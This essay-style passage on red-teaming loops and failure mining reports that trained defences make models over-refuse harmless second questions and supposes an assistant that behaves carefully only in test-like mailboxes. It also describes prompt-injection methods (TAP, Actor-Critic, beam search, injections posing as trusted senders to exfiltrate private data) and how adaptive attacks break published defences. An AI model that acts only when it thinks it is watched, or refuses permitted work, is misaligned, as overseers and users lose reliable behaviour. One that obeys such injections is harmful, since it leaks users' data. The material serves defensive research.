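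A related formula estimates the number of missing strategies. If *f*₁ strategies appear once and *f*₂ appear twice, at least about *f*₁²/(2*f*₂) remain unfound. If six of the 40 strategies appeared twice, this gives 12²/(2 × 6) = 12, for a total of about 52. The attacker would have found roughly three quarters of its strategies, but the ones it found would account for 94% of its successes, because the missing ones are rare.

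### Software testing as species discovery

Böhme applied these methods to fuzzing, a way of testing software in which a program called a fuzzer generates enormous numbers of inputs and checks for crashes. If a fuzzer finds no crash in a week, the software may be sound, or the fuzzer may have missed a bug. A red team whose attacks have stopped working faces much the same uncertainty.

In Böhme's framework, each input is an animal and each kind of program behaviour is a species. In the main example, the species are the paths that inputs take through the program's code. Böhme ran AFL, a widely used fuzzer, on a library that reads JPEG images. After 12 hours, AFL had generated 63.6 million inputs and 447 paths had appeared exactly once, so the chance that the next input would take a new path was about 7 in a million. After 24 hours, that chance was about 0.8 in a million.

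AFL had found no crashes. A crashing input would have counted as a new species, so the chance that the next input would crash the program was also at most about 8 in 10 million. A search that finds no crashes is therefore still evidence about the software, provided that the testing tools can recognise a crash and the inputs keep coming from the same fuzzer.

Estimates of the total number of paths were less steady. In Böhme's figures, the estimate fell from about 6,400 after 12 hours to about 5,200 after 24. AFL had found 5,392 paths by the end of a week, so the one-day estimate was too low. Someone who stopped after a day would have believed the search was 98% complete, when it had found at most 94% or 95% of the reachable paths.

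The method assumes that each species keeps roughly the same chance of turning up. AFL violates this assumption because it saves inputs that reach new paths and builds later inputs from them. Early in a run, this makes the estimated total too low. Discovery can also appear to level off until one lucky input reaches a new part of the program. Böhme found that the distortion shrank as discoveries became rarer. *Assessing Reliability of Statistical Maximum Coverage Estimators in Fuzzing* (2025) proposes testing how reliable such estimates are, since testers use them to decide when to stop.

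The estimate is harder to make for red teams, which may have hundreds of successes where a fuzzer has millions of inputs, and whose attacks are often variants of one another. If a search finds a new strategy and immediately tries ten rewordings, that strategy will rarely appear just once, and the estimate will be too low. A developer can reduce this problem by freezing the attacker, drawing new attacks from it independently, and counting the strategies in that sample alone.

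One attack may combine several strategies. Böhme's version of the estimate for this case divides the number of strategies seen only once by the total number of strategy uses. If the 200 attacks contained 300 strategy uses, the estimate would be 12/300 = 4%.

### Failures the attacker cannot reach

Even a perfect Good–Turing estimate describes only the attacker that produced the sample. If a strategy has no chance of appearing among that attacker's successes, then *sᵢ* = 0 and it adds nothing to either sum. Böhme makes the same point about fuzzers and compares them to ecologists' traps. A light trap doesn't catch insects that ignore light, however many nights it is left out.

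In the invented office-assistant example, the attacker's 200 successes before retraining would be about 100 emails and 100 web pages. Neither type appears just once, so the estimate is zero. The search looks complete, even though this attacker never tries pictures or long conversations.

Mode collapse has a similar effect on strategies that the attacker could once reach. Suppose the attacker with 40 strategies collapses. Of its next 200 successes, 197 use the same three strategies, two use a fourth and one uses a fifth. The estimate falls from 6% to 0.5%, although the defender hasn't changed and is still vulnerable to the other strategies. If the attacker repeats a single strategy 200 times, the estimate is zero. A developer who reads a falling estimate as growing coverage could therefore mistake a collapsed attacker for a thorough one.

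*Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security* (2026) proves what a search needs to find every attack eventually. It assumes that the list of *N* possible attacks is unchanging and that an attack stays fixed once the developer has dealt with it. If every remaining attack has a probability of at least *ε* of being found in each round, the chance that any remain after *t* rounds is at most *N*(1 − *ε*)ᵗ. (This *ε* is unrelated to the learner's error in the stalling theory.) With 40 attacks, bringing the chance below 1% takes 12 rounds if *ε* = 50% and 162 if *ε* = 5%. If *ε* = 0, as for pictures in the office example, no number of rounds is enough. Mode collapse pushes *ε* towards zero for every strategy the attacker has abandoned.

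Attacks from another source can expose this problem, as the chat-formatting attacks did for RL-Hammer's dictionary. Changing the defender can also help. Wallace and colleagues found that attacks developed against one defender did not always work on others, which is one reason to train an attacker against several.

A developer can also sample from deployment instead of from the attacker. *Blind-Spot Mass* (2026) applies Good–Turing reasoning to the situations a system meets there to estimate what share of them fall into categories with too few examples for reliable performance. The estimate describes real use, but it depends on the choice of categories, and rare attacks may not appear in the sample at all.

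Researchers can also list the types of failure before the search begins. Gu, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *STEPSAFE*, sort unsafe agent behaviour by which rule it broke, how the agent went wrong, what harm followed and where the pressure came from. In each round, they direct their attackers towards categories with too few verified cases and those where their safety monitor makes mistakes. A list like this can't include a type of failure nobody has thought of, but it makes some gaps visible. For the office assistant, a row for pictures would have shown that the attacker had made no attempts there.

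## What happens when mined failures carry wrong labels?

A wider search finds more cases, but some of them aren't failures. The loop records a failure whenever the model's output disagrees with the label, and sometimes the label is wrong. A few wrong labels do little harm in a random training sample, but mining selects for disagreement, so it collects a higher proportion of them.

### The better the model, the worse the mined data

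Suppose every example has one of two labels. A share *η* of the recorded labels is wrong, the model is wrong on a share *e* of the examples, and the two kinds of mistake are independent. The model and the label then disagree in two situations:

- The label is wrong and the model is right. This happens on a share *η*(1 − *e*) of the examples.
- The label is right and the model is wrong. This happens on a share (1 − *η*)*e*, and these are the real failures.

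The mislabelled share of the apparent failures is therefore

*η*(1 − *e*) / [*η*(1 − *e*) + (1 − *η*)*e*].

The table works this out for 100,000 examples when 1% of the labels are wrong.

| True error of the model | Real failures found | Correct outputs recorded as failures | Mislabelled share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9,900 | 900 | 8% |
| 1% | 990 | 990 | 50% |
| 0.1% | 99 | 999 | 91% |

The number of label errors in the mined data barely changes from row to row, while the real failures disappear. Label errors make up more than 50% of the mined data once the model becomes more accurate than its labels.

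Treating model mistakes and label errors as independent is a simplification, because examples that confuse people often confuse models too. When the model and the label are wrong in the same way, they agree, so the search misses the example. These shared mistakes remove equal numbers of real failures and label errors from the mined data, which pushes the mislabelled share further from 50%. If the model shares half of its mistakes with the labels, the 91% in the last row becomes 95%.

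The cache algorithm for SVMs does not protect against wrong labels. If someone forgot to label a face, the algorithm treats it as a hard negative and keeps it in the cache for as long as the detector recognises it as a face.

### Boosting with wrong labels

AdaBoost shows what happens over many rounds of training on mislabeled failures, because it keeps raising the weight of examples its classifiers get wrong. In *An Experimental Comparison of Three Methods for Constructing Ensembles of Decision Trees*, Dietterich (1999) deliberately corrupted the labels of nine datasets. He compared AdaBoost with a single decision tree and with bagging, which trains each tree on a random resample of the data and combines their votes. Each cell below gives the number of datasets on which the method was significantly better than the single tree, significantly worse, or neither.

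| Wrong labels | AdaBoost (better / worse / neither) | Bagging (better / worse / neither) |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 6 / 0 / 3 | 4 / 0 / 5 |
| 5% | 3 / 3 / 3 | 6 / 0 / 3 |
| 10% | 2 / 3 / 4 | 5 / 0 / 4 |
| 20% | 3 / 6 / 0 | 7 / 0 / 2 |

AdaBoost was the best method with clean labels but was usually worse than a single tree when 20% of the labels were wrong. Dietterich tracked the weights on one dataset with 560 corrupted training examples and 2,240 clean ones. The corrupted examples soon held half the total weight, so on average each counted four times as much as a clean one. Many of the later trees performed close to chance. Bagging doesn't give extra weight to mistakes, and each of its resamples leaves out about 37% of the examples, including some of the mislabelled ones. Dietterich thought this might explain its resilience to wrong labels but did not test the idea.

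Researchers often blamed AdaBoost's trouble with wrong labels on its steep weighting, in which the penalty for a mistake grows exponentially with the classifier's confidence. Some designed boosters with gentler penalties, but *Random classification noise defeats all convex potential boosters* (Long and Servedio, 2009) proved that this doesn't solve the problem as long as the penalty is convex. For any convex penalty and any rate of random label flips below one half, there is a dataset that the booster would learn perfectly from clean labels, but after training on noisy labels it gets half the examples wrong. Stopping the training early doesn't help.

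Their construction needs only four examples and two clues. The booster gives each clue a weight, adds up the weighted clues, and answers "positive" if the total is above zero. The correct label for all four examples is positive, and the first clue is positive for all of them, so that clue alone would classify them correctly. The last column shows the scores that minimise AdaBoost's exponential penalty when 10% of the labels are flipped, for one choice of clue values that fits the construction. The weights are about 1.27 for the first clue and 2.01 for the second.

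| Example | First clue | Second clue | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Large margin" | 1 | 0 | 1.27 |
| "Puller" | 0.05 | 0.25 | 0.57 |
| "Penalizer" (two copies) | 0.05 | −0.05 | −0.04 |

With clean labels, the booster could raise the first weight until all four scores were comfortably positive. With noise, one in ten copies of the large-margin example has a negative label, and a high first weight produces a very large loss on each of those copies. The booster therefore keeps the first weight low, which leaves the other three examples with scores near zero. It can raise the puller's score by increasing the second weight. This lowers the scores of the two penalizers, but the second clue is five times as strong in the puller, so the total loss falls even though both penalizers end up with negative scores and are misclassified.

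Researchers dispute how broadly the theorem applies. In *Random Classification Noise does not defeat All Convex Potential Boosters*, Mansour, Nock and Williamson (2023) argue that the failure comes from using a weighted sum, not from the penalty or the algorithm. A more flexible model could give the large-margin example a cautious score without changing the scores of the others. Long and Servedio themselves point to boosters with a branching structure that provably tolerate random noise. A language model isn't a weighted sum of fixed clues, so their theorem doesn't imply that retraining one on noisy failures must go wrong.

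Shirali and colleagues study a setting closer to a red-team loop. They assume that a share *δ* of inputs has random labels, perhaps because annotators can't agree, and that all other labels are correct. If *δ* is greater than the learner's error *ε*, the random examples eventually make up at least a fixed share of the training data, however small *δ* is. The proof holds for a number of rounds proportional to *δ*/*ε*, so it covers more rounds when the learner is more accurate.

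Suppose 5% of inputs have coin-toss labels and *ε* is 1%. The first model's predictions differ from the labels on half of those inputs, or 2.5% of all inputs, and it makes real mistakes on at most another 1%. Inputs with coin-toss labels therefore make up at least 71% of the first error report. If the next training set is half original data and half error report, their share rises from 5% to at least 38% in one round. Shirali and colleagues warn that models trained on such data may do unexpectedly badly on the inputs that do have a right answer.

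### Objects that nobody labelled

In object detection, most wrong labels are omissions. Annotators draw boxes around the objects they notice, and training normally treats everything outside the boxes as background. *Object Detection as a Positive-Unlabeled Problem* (Yang, Liang and Carin, 2020) shows unlabelled people and bottles in PASCAL VOC, unlabelled people in COCO, and unlabelled nodules in a collection of medical scans. When a good detector finds these objects, the search for failures records them as false alarms.

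To measure the harm from missing labels, Yang and colleagues deleted some at random. For the same number of labelled objects, detectors did better with fewer, fully labelled images than with more, partly labelled ones. They also changed the loss to treat the area outside the labelled boxes as a mixture of background and unlabelled objects. It penalizes the detector for every object it reports there, then subtracts an estimate of the penalty due to unlabelled objects. This recovered part of the lost accuracy. With the datasets' original labels, the new loss gained only 0.2 points on VOC and 0.3 on COCO, so the labels already missing from those datasets did little harm to ordinary training.

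Fast R-CNN takes a simpler precaution by sampling background only beside labelled objects, where a second, unlabelled object is unlikely. But *Soft Sampling for Robust Object Detection* (2018) points out that the detector then never trains on a bottle that looks like a pedestrian but is far from any real one.

Face recognition has a similar problem. *FaceNet* (2015) describes a network that places photographs of the same person close together and photographs of different people far apart. It learns from triplets of an anchor photograph, another of the same person, and one of someone else. The hardest negative is the photograph of someone else that the network places closest to the anchor. *FaceNet* warns that mislabelled and poor-quality faces would dominate a search for the hardest examples across the whole training set of over 100 million images. If one person's photographs are filed under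 two names, the hardest negative will usually be another photograph of that person.

They therefore searched only within batches of around 1,800 images, where such a duplicate would seldom turn up. They also preferred semi-hard negatives, which are slightly further from the anchor than the matching photograph is. The reason they gave was that training on the hardest negatives could make the network collapse and put every face at the same point. The rule should also exclude many mislabelled faces, since another photograph of the same person is likely to be too close to the anchor to qualify.

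Mining can still be worthwhile when some of the labels are wrong. In *Unsupervised Hard Example Mining from Videos for Improved Object Detection*, Jin, RoyChowdhury and colleagues collected hard negatives from video without human labels. They ran a detector on every frame and assumed that a detection was false if it had no match in the surrounding frames. When they checked 511 of the mined non-faces by hand, 453 were correct, 16 were faces, and 42 were too unclear to decide. The labels were less accurate for pedestrians, with 244 of 328 correct and 21 unclear.

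Retraining on these pedestrian data still lowered the detector's miss rate, averaged over several false-alarm levels, from 23.8% to 18.8%, while training for longer on the old data lowered it only to 22.4%. Jin and colleagues caution that adding online hard example mining would magnify the remaining label errors and can make the detector worse.

### Search results that do answer the question

The damage is easiest to see in text retrieval, where a model called a retriever finds passages that answer a question. Developers train it on questions, each with one or more passages marked as relevant and others treated as irrelevant, called negatives. They often mine the negatives by taking the current retriever's top results and removing the passages marked as relevant. MS MARCO, a standard dataset built from real search queries, has 8.8 million passages, but its annotators looked at only a few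 per question.

*RocketQA* (2020) reports a manual check of the top-ranked unmarked passages for 100 of these questions, which found that about 70% were relevant or highly relevant. Even if every question had 100 unmarked answers, a random passage would be one of them only once in 88,000 draws, so nearly all of the contamination comes from mining.

Wrong labels had a large effect on training. The retriever was measured by mean reciprocal rank, in which a question scores 1 if its first relevant passage ranks first, ½ if it ranks second, and so on, or 0 if none appears in the top ten. These scores are averaged and multiplied by 100. With negatives taken from other questions, the retriever scored 33.3. Adding raw mined negatives lowered the score to 26.0, while adding only those that a slower and more accurate model was confident were irrelevant raised it to 36.4. Raw negatives did much less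 harm on Natural Questions, a dataset of Google searches. They lowered the share of questions with an answer in the top five results from 68.9% to 68.0%, while filtered negatives raised it to 73.2%.

*Condenser* (2021) reports that raw negatives improved both its own retriever and one built on BERT, and notes that this contradicts *RocketQA*. It suggests that its retriever may have mined better negatives. It also estimates that *RocketQA*'s filter takes thousands of times as much compute as the mining itself.

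### Relabelling the mined negatives

Language models now do some of this checking. In *Fixing Data That Hurts Performance*, Thakur, Zhang and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o-mini, a cheap OpenAI model, look for relevant passages among the negatives in seven retrieval datasets. The larger GPT-4o then rechecked the passages that GPT-4o-mini flagged. It confirmed at least one false negative for 67% of the training questions in MS MARCO (326,301 of 485,823), though the paper's text gives the figure as 56%. The share was about 3% in a dataset of scientific papers.

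*ARHN* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) used an open-weight model, Qwen3-32B, to copy out the sentence in each passage that best answered the question, if there was one, and then rank these answers. It relabeled a negative as a positive if it ranked above the marked passage, and dropped it as ambiguous if it ranked below but still offered some answer.

Both groups trained the same small retriever, E5-base, and tested it on 16 datasets. The table shows average nDCG@10, a score from 0 to 1 for how well the top ten results are ordered.

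| Treatment of suspected false negatives | Thakur and colleagues | Choi and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Leave them as negatives | 0.508 | 0.508 |
| Discard the whole training question | 0.506 | not tested |
| Discard only the suspect passages | 0.511 | 0.510 |
| Relabel them as relevant | 0.515 | 0.511 |
| Relabel the better answers, discard the weaker | not tested | 0.521 |

Throwing out every affected question was slightly worse than doing nothing, because it removed good examples along with the bad label. Relabelling worked better than discarding because it turned a harmful example into a useful one. The gains were small overall but larger on the seven datasets least like the training data, where the average rose from 0.425 to about 0.445 in both projects.

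Whether relabelling helped depended on the quality of the judge. When Choi and colleagues used the smaller Qwen3-8B as the judge, the retriever scored 0.501, below the 0.508 it reached without relabelling. The smaller model promoted and discarded too many negatives. Out of ten per question, it promoted an average of 3.1 to positives and discarded 3.9, compared with 1.6 and 2.2 for Qwen3-32B.

Both groups also compared their judges' labels with people's, using Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for agreement no better than chance and 1 for perfect agreement. On 670 pairs of questions and negatives, Thakur and colleagues found a kappa of 0.32 for GPT-4o-mini and 0.39 for GPT-4o. On 500 pairs, Choi and colleagues found 0.31 for Qwen3-8B and 0.37 for Qwen3-32B. If a judge and a person each call half the pairs relevant, a kappa of 0.39 means they agree on about 70%. These were difficult samples, drawn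 from questions where a model had already found a false negative. Agreement on ordinary pairs is probably higher, but mined data also consist of difficult cases.

Some of the errors were plain misreadings. One training question asked which was a food magazine, *Latin Mass Magazine* or *Saveur*. GPT-4o marked a passage about *Food & Wine* as a correct answer.

### Automated judges in red-teaming

In a red-team loop, an automated judge, either a program or a language model, usually assigns every label. If the judge wrongly records a harmless answer as a failure, developers train the model to refuse a request it had handled well. Enough of these errors lead to over-blocking, where the model refuses requests it should answer.

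Suppose a judge catches 95% of real failures and wrongly flags 2% of good answers (both figures are invented). When 30% of attacks succeed, about 5% of the recorded failures are false. With the same judge, the false share rises to 68% once retraining has reduced the true success rate to 1%, and to 95% at a success rate of 0.1%. A developer who checked the judge's verdicts only in the first round would end up training mostly on its mistakes.

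The grading mistake in the GPT-Red team's replay of human-written injections is a small example of why even a very good judge's positive verdicts need checking when the defender is as strong as GPT-5.6.

An attacker trained by reinforcement learning can raise the share of mislabeled examples in the mined data well above what the formula predicts, because its reward depends on the judge's verdict. If the judge reliably mistakes one kind of harmless answer for a harmful one, prompts that draw out that answer get the same reward as real attacks and may be easier to write. Training then steers the attacker toward those prompts.

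The loop's own score is unlikely to reveal the problem. A model that has learned to refuse the disputed requests produces fewer answers that the judge flags, so the attack success rate falls whether or not the recorded failures were real. The kappa figures from retrieval don't apply to harmfulness, which is a different judgement, but they show why developers should measure a judge's accuracy on the cases that mining selects. A judge can look accurate on a random sample, where most answers are easy to grade, and still be wrong about most of the failures it reports.

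### What each remedy loses

*Repeated human labelling* works best when people recheck only the apparent failures. In the last row of the first table, that means rechecking 1,098 examples instead of 100,000. If the second labeller is wrong 5% of the time, independently of the first label, the mislabelled share falls from 91% to 35%. A third labeller of the same quality reduces it to about 3%, but by then the labellers have wrongly rejected about ten of the 99 real failures. Rechecking can't recover failures where the model and the label made the same mistake, because those never showed up as failures. Extra labellers can't settle cases with no clear answer, like the 42 unclear faces that Jin and colleagues found. Checking every failure several times, as in Adversarial NLI, also gets expensive over many rounds.

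*Programmatic checks*, like those in the IH-Challenge tasks, avoid most questions of judgement, so a developer who mines only failures that a program can grade will have cleaner labels. But those failures will cover a narrower range, because it's hard to write a program that detects dangerous medical advice or cruelty in a story. The labels can also still be wrong, for example when a literal check for a secret PIN misses a model that gives the PIN in words instead of digits.

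*Matched harmless examples* are requests that resemble attacks but deserve a normal answer. Adding them to the training data doesn't correct the wrong labels, but it limits the over-blocking those labels cause. In Guo and colleagues' experiment, it also slightly reduced robustness. This works less well if the judge has also recorded similar requests as failures, because the training data then contain contradictory instructions about the same kind of prompt.

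*Discarding the hardest cases* is the remedy that takes the least work. *Dense Text Retrieval based on Pretrained Language Models* (2022), a survey, describes a version called SimANS, which samples negatives that rank near the marked passage and are neither too hard nor too easy. Such negatives are less likely to be unmarked answers, and SimANS's developers found them more informative. But when the model confidently contradicts a label, the label may be wrong or the model may have a serious blind spot, and the size of the loss doesn't show which. For a retriever, losing some real failures may be acceptable if the data is cleaner. But developers of a safety filter are looking for dangerous requests that the model confidently treats as harmless, and this rule would discard them. A developer who uses such a rule can have people label a random sample of the discarded cases to estimate how many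 real failures it removes.

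## Does the model fix the weakness or learn to recognise the attack?

A correct label tells the model what it should have done on one input, but not why. When the office assistant from the invented example trains on emails that hijacked it, retraining favours any change that makes it ignore the instructions in those emails, and at least three changes would do so:

- *The right rule.* The assistant treats the text of an email as information from its sender, never as an order from the user.
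- *Surface marks.* As in the earlier case of overfitting, the assistant learns only to disregard the fake administrator's notice that opens all the attacker's emails.
- *Signs of a test.* The attacker works in a test mailbox with invented names and few old messages, and the assistant becomes careful only in mailboxes like that.

| What the assistant learned | Mined attacks, replayed | Same attacker, next round | New attacker, same test mailbox | Attackers in real use |
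|---|---|---|---|---|
| The right rule | Fail | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Surface marks | Fail | Fail until it drops the notice | Succeed | Succeed |
| Signs of a test | Fail | Fail | Fail | Succeed |

The loop produces only the first two columns of results, and those can look the same in all three cases. An assistant that has learned to recognise surface marks also ignores genuine notices from administrators. Even a new attacker can't expose an assistant that behaves well only in tests unless the developer also makes the mailbox realistic. A real model may learn a mixture of all three.

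### A defence against a single jump

Image classifiers provide an extreme case of a model that resists the attack used in training but keeps the weakness. An attacker can often make a classifier fail by slightly changing each colour value in a picture, typically by at most 8 on a scale of 0 to 255. In adversarial training, developers use the model's current weights to compute such a change for every training picture, then train on the altered picture. This amounts to a round of failure mining at every update.

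The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) computes the change in one step. It takes the gradient, which shows how the loss would respond to a tiny change in each colour value, and moves every value by the full amount allowed, *r*, in whichever direction raises the loss:

change = *r* × sign(gradient).

Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many smaller steps instead. It recomputes the gradient after each one and pulls back any value that has gone past the limit. PGD is a stronger attack, but training with it takes several times as much computation.

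A classifier trained with FGSM alone can become fairly robust, then abruptly lose all its robustness to PGD. Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020) named this catastrophic overfitting in *Fast is better than free*. *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training* (Andriushchenko and Flammarion, 2020) recorded one such collapse on CIFAR-10. Around the 23rd pass through the training data, accuracy under FGSM jumped from 43.5% to 86.7% while accuracy under PGD fell from 40.1% to 0.0%, so a developer who tested only against FGSM would have missed the failure.

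Both figures come from test pictures that the classifier had never seen, so holding out some pictures would not have revealed the problem. *Understanding Catastrophic Overfitting in Adversarial Training* (2021) therefore describes the problem as overfitting to the weaker attack, not to the training data. FGSM uses the current model's gradient every time, so the attack adapted to each new version of the classifier, but only in a very limited way.

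FGSM finds the worst change only if the loss keeps rising from the original picture to the edge of the allowed range. Suppose a single colour value may move by up to 8, and the loss climbs steadily from 1 at the original value to 3 at +8. FGSM jumps to +8 and finds the worst case. Training could fix the weakness by flattening the slope, but it could also bend the curve so that the loss reaches 3 at +4 and drops to 0.5 at +8. FGSM still jumps to +8, where the classifier is now right, and misses the peak at +4. PGD finds that peak because it moves in steps of 2.

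Andriushchenko and Flammarion measured this bending by comparing the gradient at each picture with the gradient at a random point nearby. The two gradients were far less similar once the collapse began. Penalising this difference during training prevented the collapse.

Wong and colleagues had suspected that the attacks lacked variety, because FGSM nearly always moves each value by the full amount. When they started the jump from a random point, accuracy under PGD rose from 0% to 44%, compared with 51% for a classifier trained on PGD in a similarly fast set-up. Andriushchenko and Flammarion tested this explanation by training with PGD but pushing every change out to the extremes that FGSM uses, and accuracy stayed at about 50.5%. The random start had helped mainly by making the changes smaller on average, and training with it still failed when they raised the limit from 8 to 10. For these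 classifiers, how well the attacker searched mattered more than how varied its attacks were. The prompt injection results from He and colleagues pointed more towards variety, but injections can differ in strategy, whereas these image changes are all small shifts in colour.

The training data can cause the collapse as well as the attack. In *Catastrophic overfitting can be induced with discriminative non-robust features*, Ortiz-Jimenez, de Jorge and colleagues (2022) induced it by adding features to natural images. These features helped the classifier recognise the images but were not enough to make it robust.

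Wong and colleagues also found a partial remedy that needed little extra compute. They kept training on a weak attack, but regularly measured accuracy under PGD, a stronger one, on a small batch of training pictures and stopped training when it dropped. One run that would have ended at 0% accuracy ended at 38.9% instead.

### Harmless text that looks like an attack

Language models can also learn to recognise attacks by cruder signs, such as where they usually appear. Training examples of prompt injection tend to put the planted instruction late in the prompt, after legitimate text. In *Defenses Against Prompt Attacks Learn Surface Heuristics*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested whether SecAlign and the earlier StruQ, two defences that fine-tune a model on such examples, had taught models to treat anything in that position as a likely attack. They put two unrelated, harmless exam questions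 into one prompt.

Given two questions from MMLU, a test of general knowledge, Llama-3 with the StruQ defence refused 6% of first questions and 90% of second ones. Without StruQ, it refused 0.5% and 4%. The defence reduced its accuracy on the second question from 62% to 5%. Mistral with SecAlign similarly refused 1.1% of first questions and 89.6% of second ones. A retraining loop that scored only attacks would count these refusals as success, because the known attacks also come late in the prompt.

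The evidence on suspicious words is weaker. Li and colleagues report that some filters, which screen prompts before the model sees them, rejected harmless prompts 40 to 49 percentage points more often when they contained words common in attacks. But that compares two different collections of prompts. Deleting the words from the same prompts cut the rejection rate of one filter, ProtectAI, from 53.9% to 23.8%, so the words explain much of its behaviour. They explain little of the behaviour of another filter, LakeraGuard, whose rejection rate fell only from 58.5% to 47.7%.

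### Old attacks and new ones

Replayed attacks have the same recognisable features as before, so a static test can't distinguish a model that learned the right rule from one that learned those features. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) developed new attacks against 12 published defences. For most of these defences, the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero. The team used several kinds of automated search and a competition with over 500 human participants, and chose the method they thought most likely to work against each defence. The new attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences.

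Three of the 12 defences involved training the model on attacks. Meta-SecAlign's developers had reported that 2% of AgentDojo's static attacks succeeded against it, but an adaptive search raised the success rate to 96%. Another adaptive attacker, trained by reinforcement learning, succeeded in every case tested against StruQ and in every HarmBench case against Circuit Breakers, a defence against jailbreaks. Many of the successful texts were written to look like messages from a more trusted source, or presented the attacker's task as a necessary step in the user's own.

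Nasr and colleagues compare these failures with the history of image classifiers, where training on fixed or weak attacks also failed. Training worked when it used strong attacks optimised against the current model, but it made the classifiers robust only to the kinds of attack it included. Similarly, some Go programs that retrained on one winning trick still lost to variations of it.

The attackers in this study had large computing budgets, so the results show that someone can break these defences, but not how often an ordinary attacker would succeed. The 12 defences were also tested on different benchmarks, which makes their scores hard to compare.

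Two studies from June 2026 still found a gap between static and adaptive attacks. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) reports adaptive success rates of up to 50% against defences that stopped nearly all static attacks. But the static rate was measured on 420 cases and the adaptive rate on only 40, chosen because they were vulnerable, which probably widened the gap. *AutoDojo* (2026), a benchmark that writes new injections for each defence, achieved a meaningful success rate against most defences that had stopped the static attack. Its injections did worse than the static attack against some weak defences, partly because it wasn't allowed to reuse existing ones, so an adaptive attack is not always the stronger test.

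Even a large gap doesn't show how much the training achieved. If an adaptive attack succeeds 96% of the time on a retrained model, the training may have done nothing or made the attack slightly harder. To find out, a developer has to run an equally adaptive attack on the model from before the training.

### Gemini 2.0 and Gemini 2.5

Google DeepMind made this comparison with two versions of its Gemini model in *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (Shi, Lin and colleagues, 2025). The researchers tested whether text planted in an email or a calendar entry could make Gemini send a user's private data to an attacker. An attack succeeded only if Gemini called the right tool with the right data, which a program could check. The attacker knew neither the private data nor the earlier conversation, so a single text had to work in many conversations. ASR here means the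 share of held-out conversations in which the attacker's best text worked.

They built the training data in three steps:

1. They invented a wide range of conversations, with different tools, requests and types of private data.
2. They ran three automated attacks. Actor-Critic has one model draft an injection and another suggest improvements. Beam Search adds random fragments of text and keeps those that make success more likely. TAP, short for "tree of attacks with pruning", develops several lines of attack and drops the weak ones. A fourth method used the successful texts as models for thousands more, in other styles and settings.
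3. They produced a safe response to each successful attack by adding a warning to the prompt after the planted text. They kept a response only if the attack had failed and a separate classifier found that Gemini had carried out the user's request.

The final examples paired the attacked conversation with the safe response. The responses came from the model itself, so they stayed close to its normal style, and training on them was less likely to damage its other abilities. Google fine-tuned Gemini 2.5 on these examples and also used reinforcement learning, which didn't need the prepared responses. Gemini 2.5 Flash matched other leading models on a public leaderboard of user preferences, and the researchers saw no noticeable loss on ordinary tasks.

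They also used different tools in the training and test data. Of the two tools below, email was in the training data and the calendar was not. The private data and conversations also differed between training and test, but the attack algorithms were the same.

They first replayed 1,799 prompts containing attack texts optimised against Gemini 2.0. The prompts involved five tools that were not in the training data. These attacks succeeded 92% of the time on Gemini 2.0 and 18% of the time on Gemini 2.5. Then they ran the three attacks afresh against Gemini 2.5, with a passport number as the target.

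| Tool and attack | Gemini 2.0 | Gemini 2.5 | Fall, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Email (in training), TAP | 99.8% | 53.6% | 46.2 |
| Email, Actor-Critic | 66.2% | 40.8% | 25.4 |
| Email, Beam Search | 74.8% | 4.2% | 70.6 |
| Calendar (held out), TAP | 100% | 94.6% | 5.4 |
| Calendar, Actor-Critic | 96.8% | 59.6% | 37.2 |
| Calendar, Beam Search | 98.6% | 0% | 98.6 |

Shi and colleagues report an average reduction of about 47%. Their table shows that these are percentage points. The average attack success rate roughly halved, from 89% to 42%. The gain was real but much smaller than the static test suggested, and the researchers acknowledge that the static test alone would have misled them.

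Attack success rates fell by an average of about 47 points for both email and the calendar, which is good evidence that Gemini learned something that applies beyond the tools it trained on. But the gains were uneven. Beam Search, which leaves odd strings of characters in the text, almost stopped working. TAP and Actor-Critic write ordinary prose, and their success rates fell by an average of 36 points for email and 21 for the calendar. Plausibly, Gemini learned to distrust strange-looking text wherever it appeared and learned less about fluent instructions from the wrong source, but the study didn't test this.

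The comparison is also confounded, because Gemini 2.5 differed from Gemini 2.0 in far more than its training on attacks. Shi and colleagues suspect that Gemini 2.5's greater ability made the reduction smaller, since models that follow instructions better can be easier to hijack. They don't report results for a version of Gemini 2.5 trained without the attack data, which would have settled the question.

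In the held-out calendar case, a warning in the prompt protected the model better than the training did. TAP succeeded 10.8% of the time against Gemini 2.0 with the warning, 94.6% against Gemini 2.5 without it, and 6.2% against Gemini 2.5 with it. The warning told the model not to reveal private information, which would also hinder a user who wanted to share some. Shi and colleagues think the warning may work less well against multi-step attacks.

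### Browser agents that resist handwritten attacks

By 2026, handwritten injections often failed completely against browser agents. *Domain-Conditioned Safety in Frontier Computer-Using Agents* (Saban, 2026) tested Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 on tasks such as requesting leave through a staff website. No attack succeeded in 140 test runs. If the runs were independent, the true success rate for this mix of attacks and tasks is probably below 2.6%. Earlier papers had reported success rates of 42% to 98% for some of the same types of attack.

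Saban attributes most of the difference to wording. The earlier attackers had often optimised their texts automatically, while the new study used handwritten imitations based on the papers' descriptions. These imitations may resemble attacks that safety training already covers. If so, the models could have learned to recognise familiar attacks but remain vulnerable to less familiar ones.

The experiment can't establish this, because the models changed along with the wording. The 98% figure, for example, was RL-Hammer's result against GPT-4o, a much older model. In Anthropic's own test, repeated attempts at browser injection succeeded in 49.36% of scenarios against Sonnet 4.5 and 1.29% against Sonnet 4.6. That suggests the newer model was more resistant, and not only to handwritten attacks.

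Nobody can easily rerun the old attacks to find out. In four of the six papers that Saban checked, the developer had retired the target model and the researchers had not released their optimised texts. Saban ran an automated attacker 100 times without success, but it tried only five random additions to each text. It could learn only from successful attacks, so it had nothing to learn from.

A smaller caveat is that the 140 runs exclude 18 from a banking task whose correct answer changed during the experiment, and the raw count had recorded two of those 18 as successful attacks. Also, the agents could complete the underlying task in only 28 of the 40 runs that imitated published attacks. An agent that can't do its task may fail to follow the attacker's instructions for the same reason.

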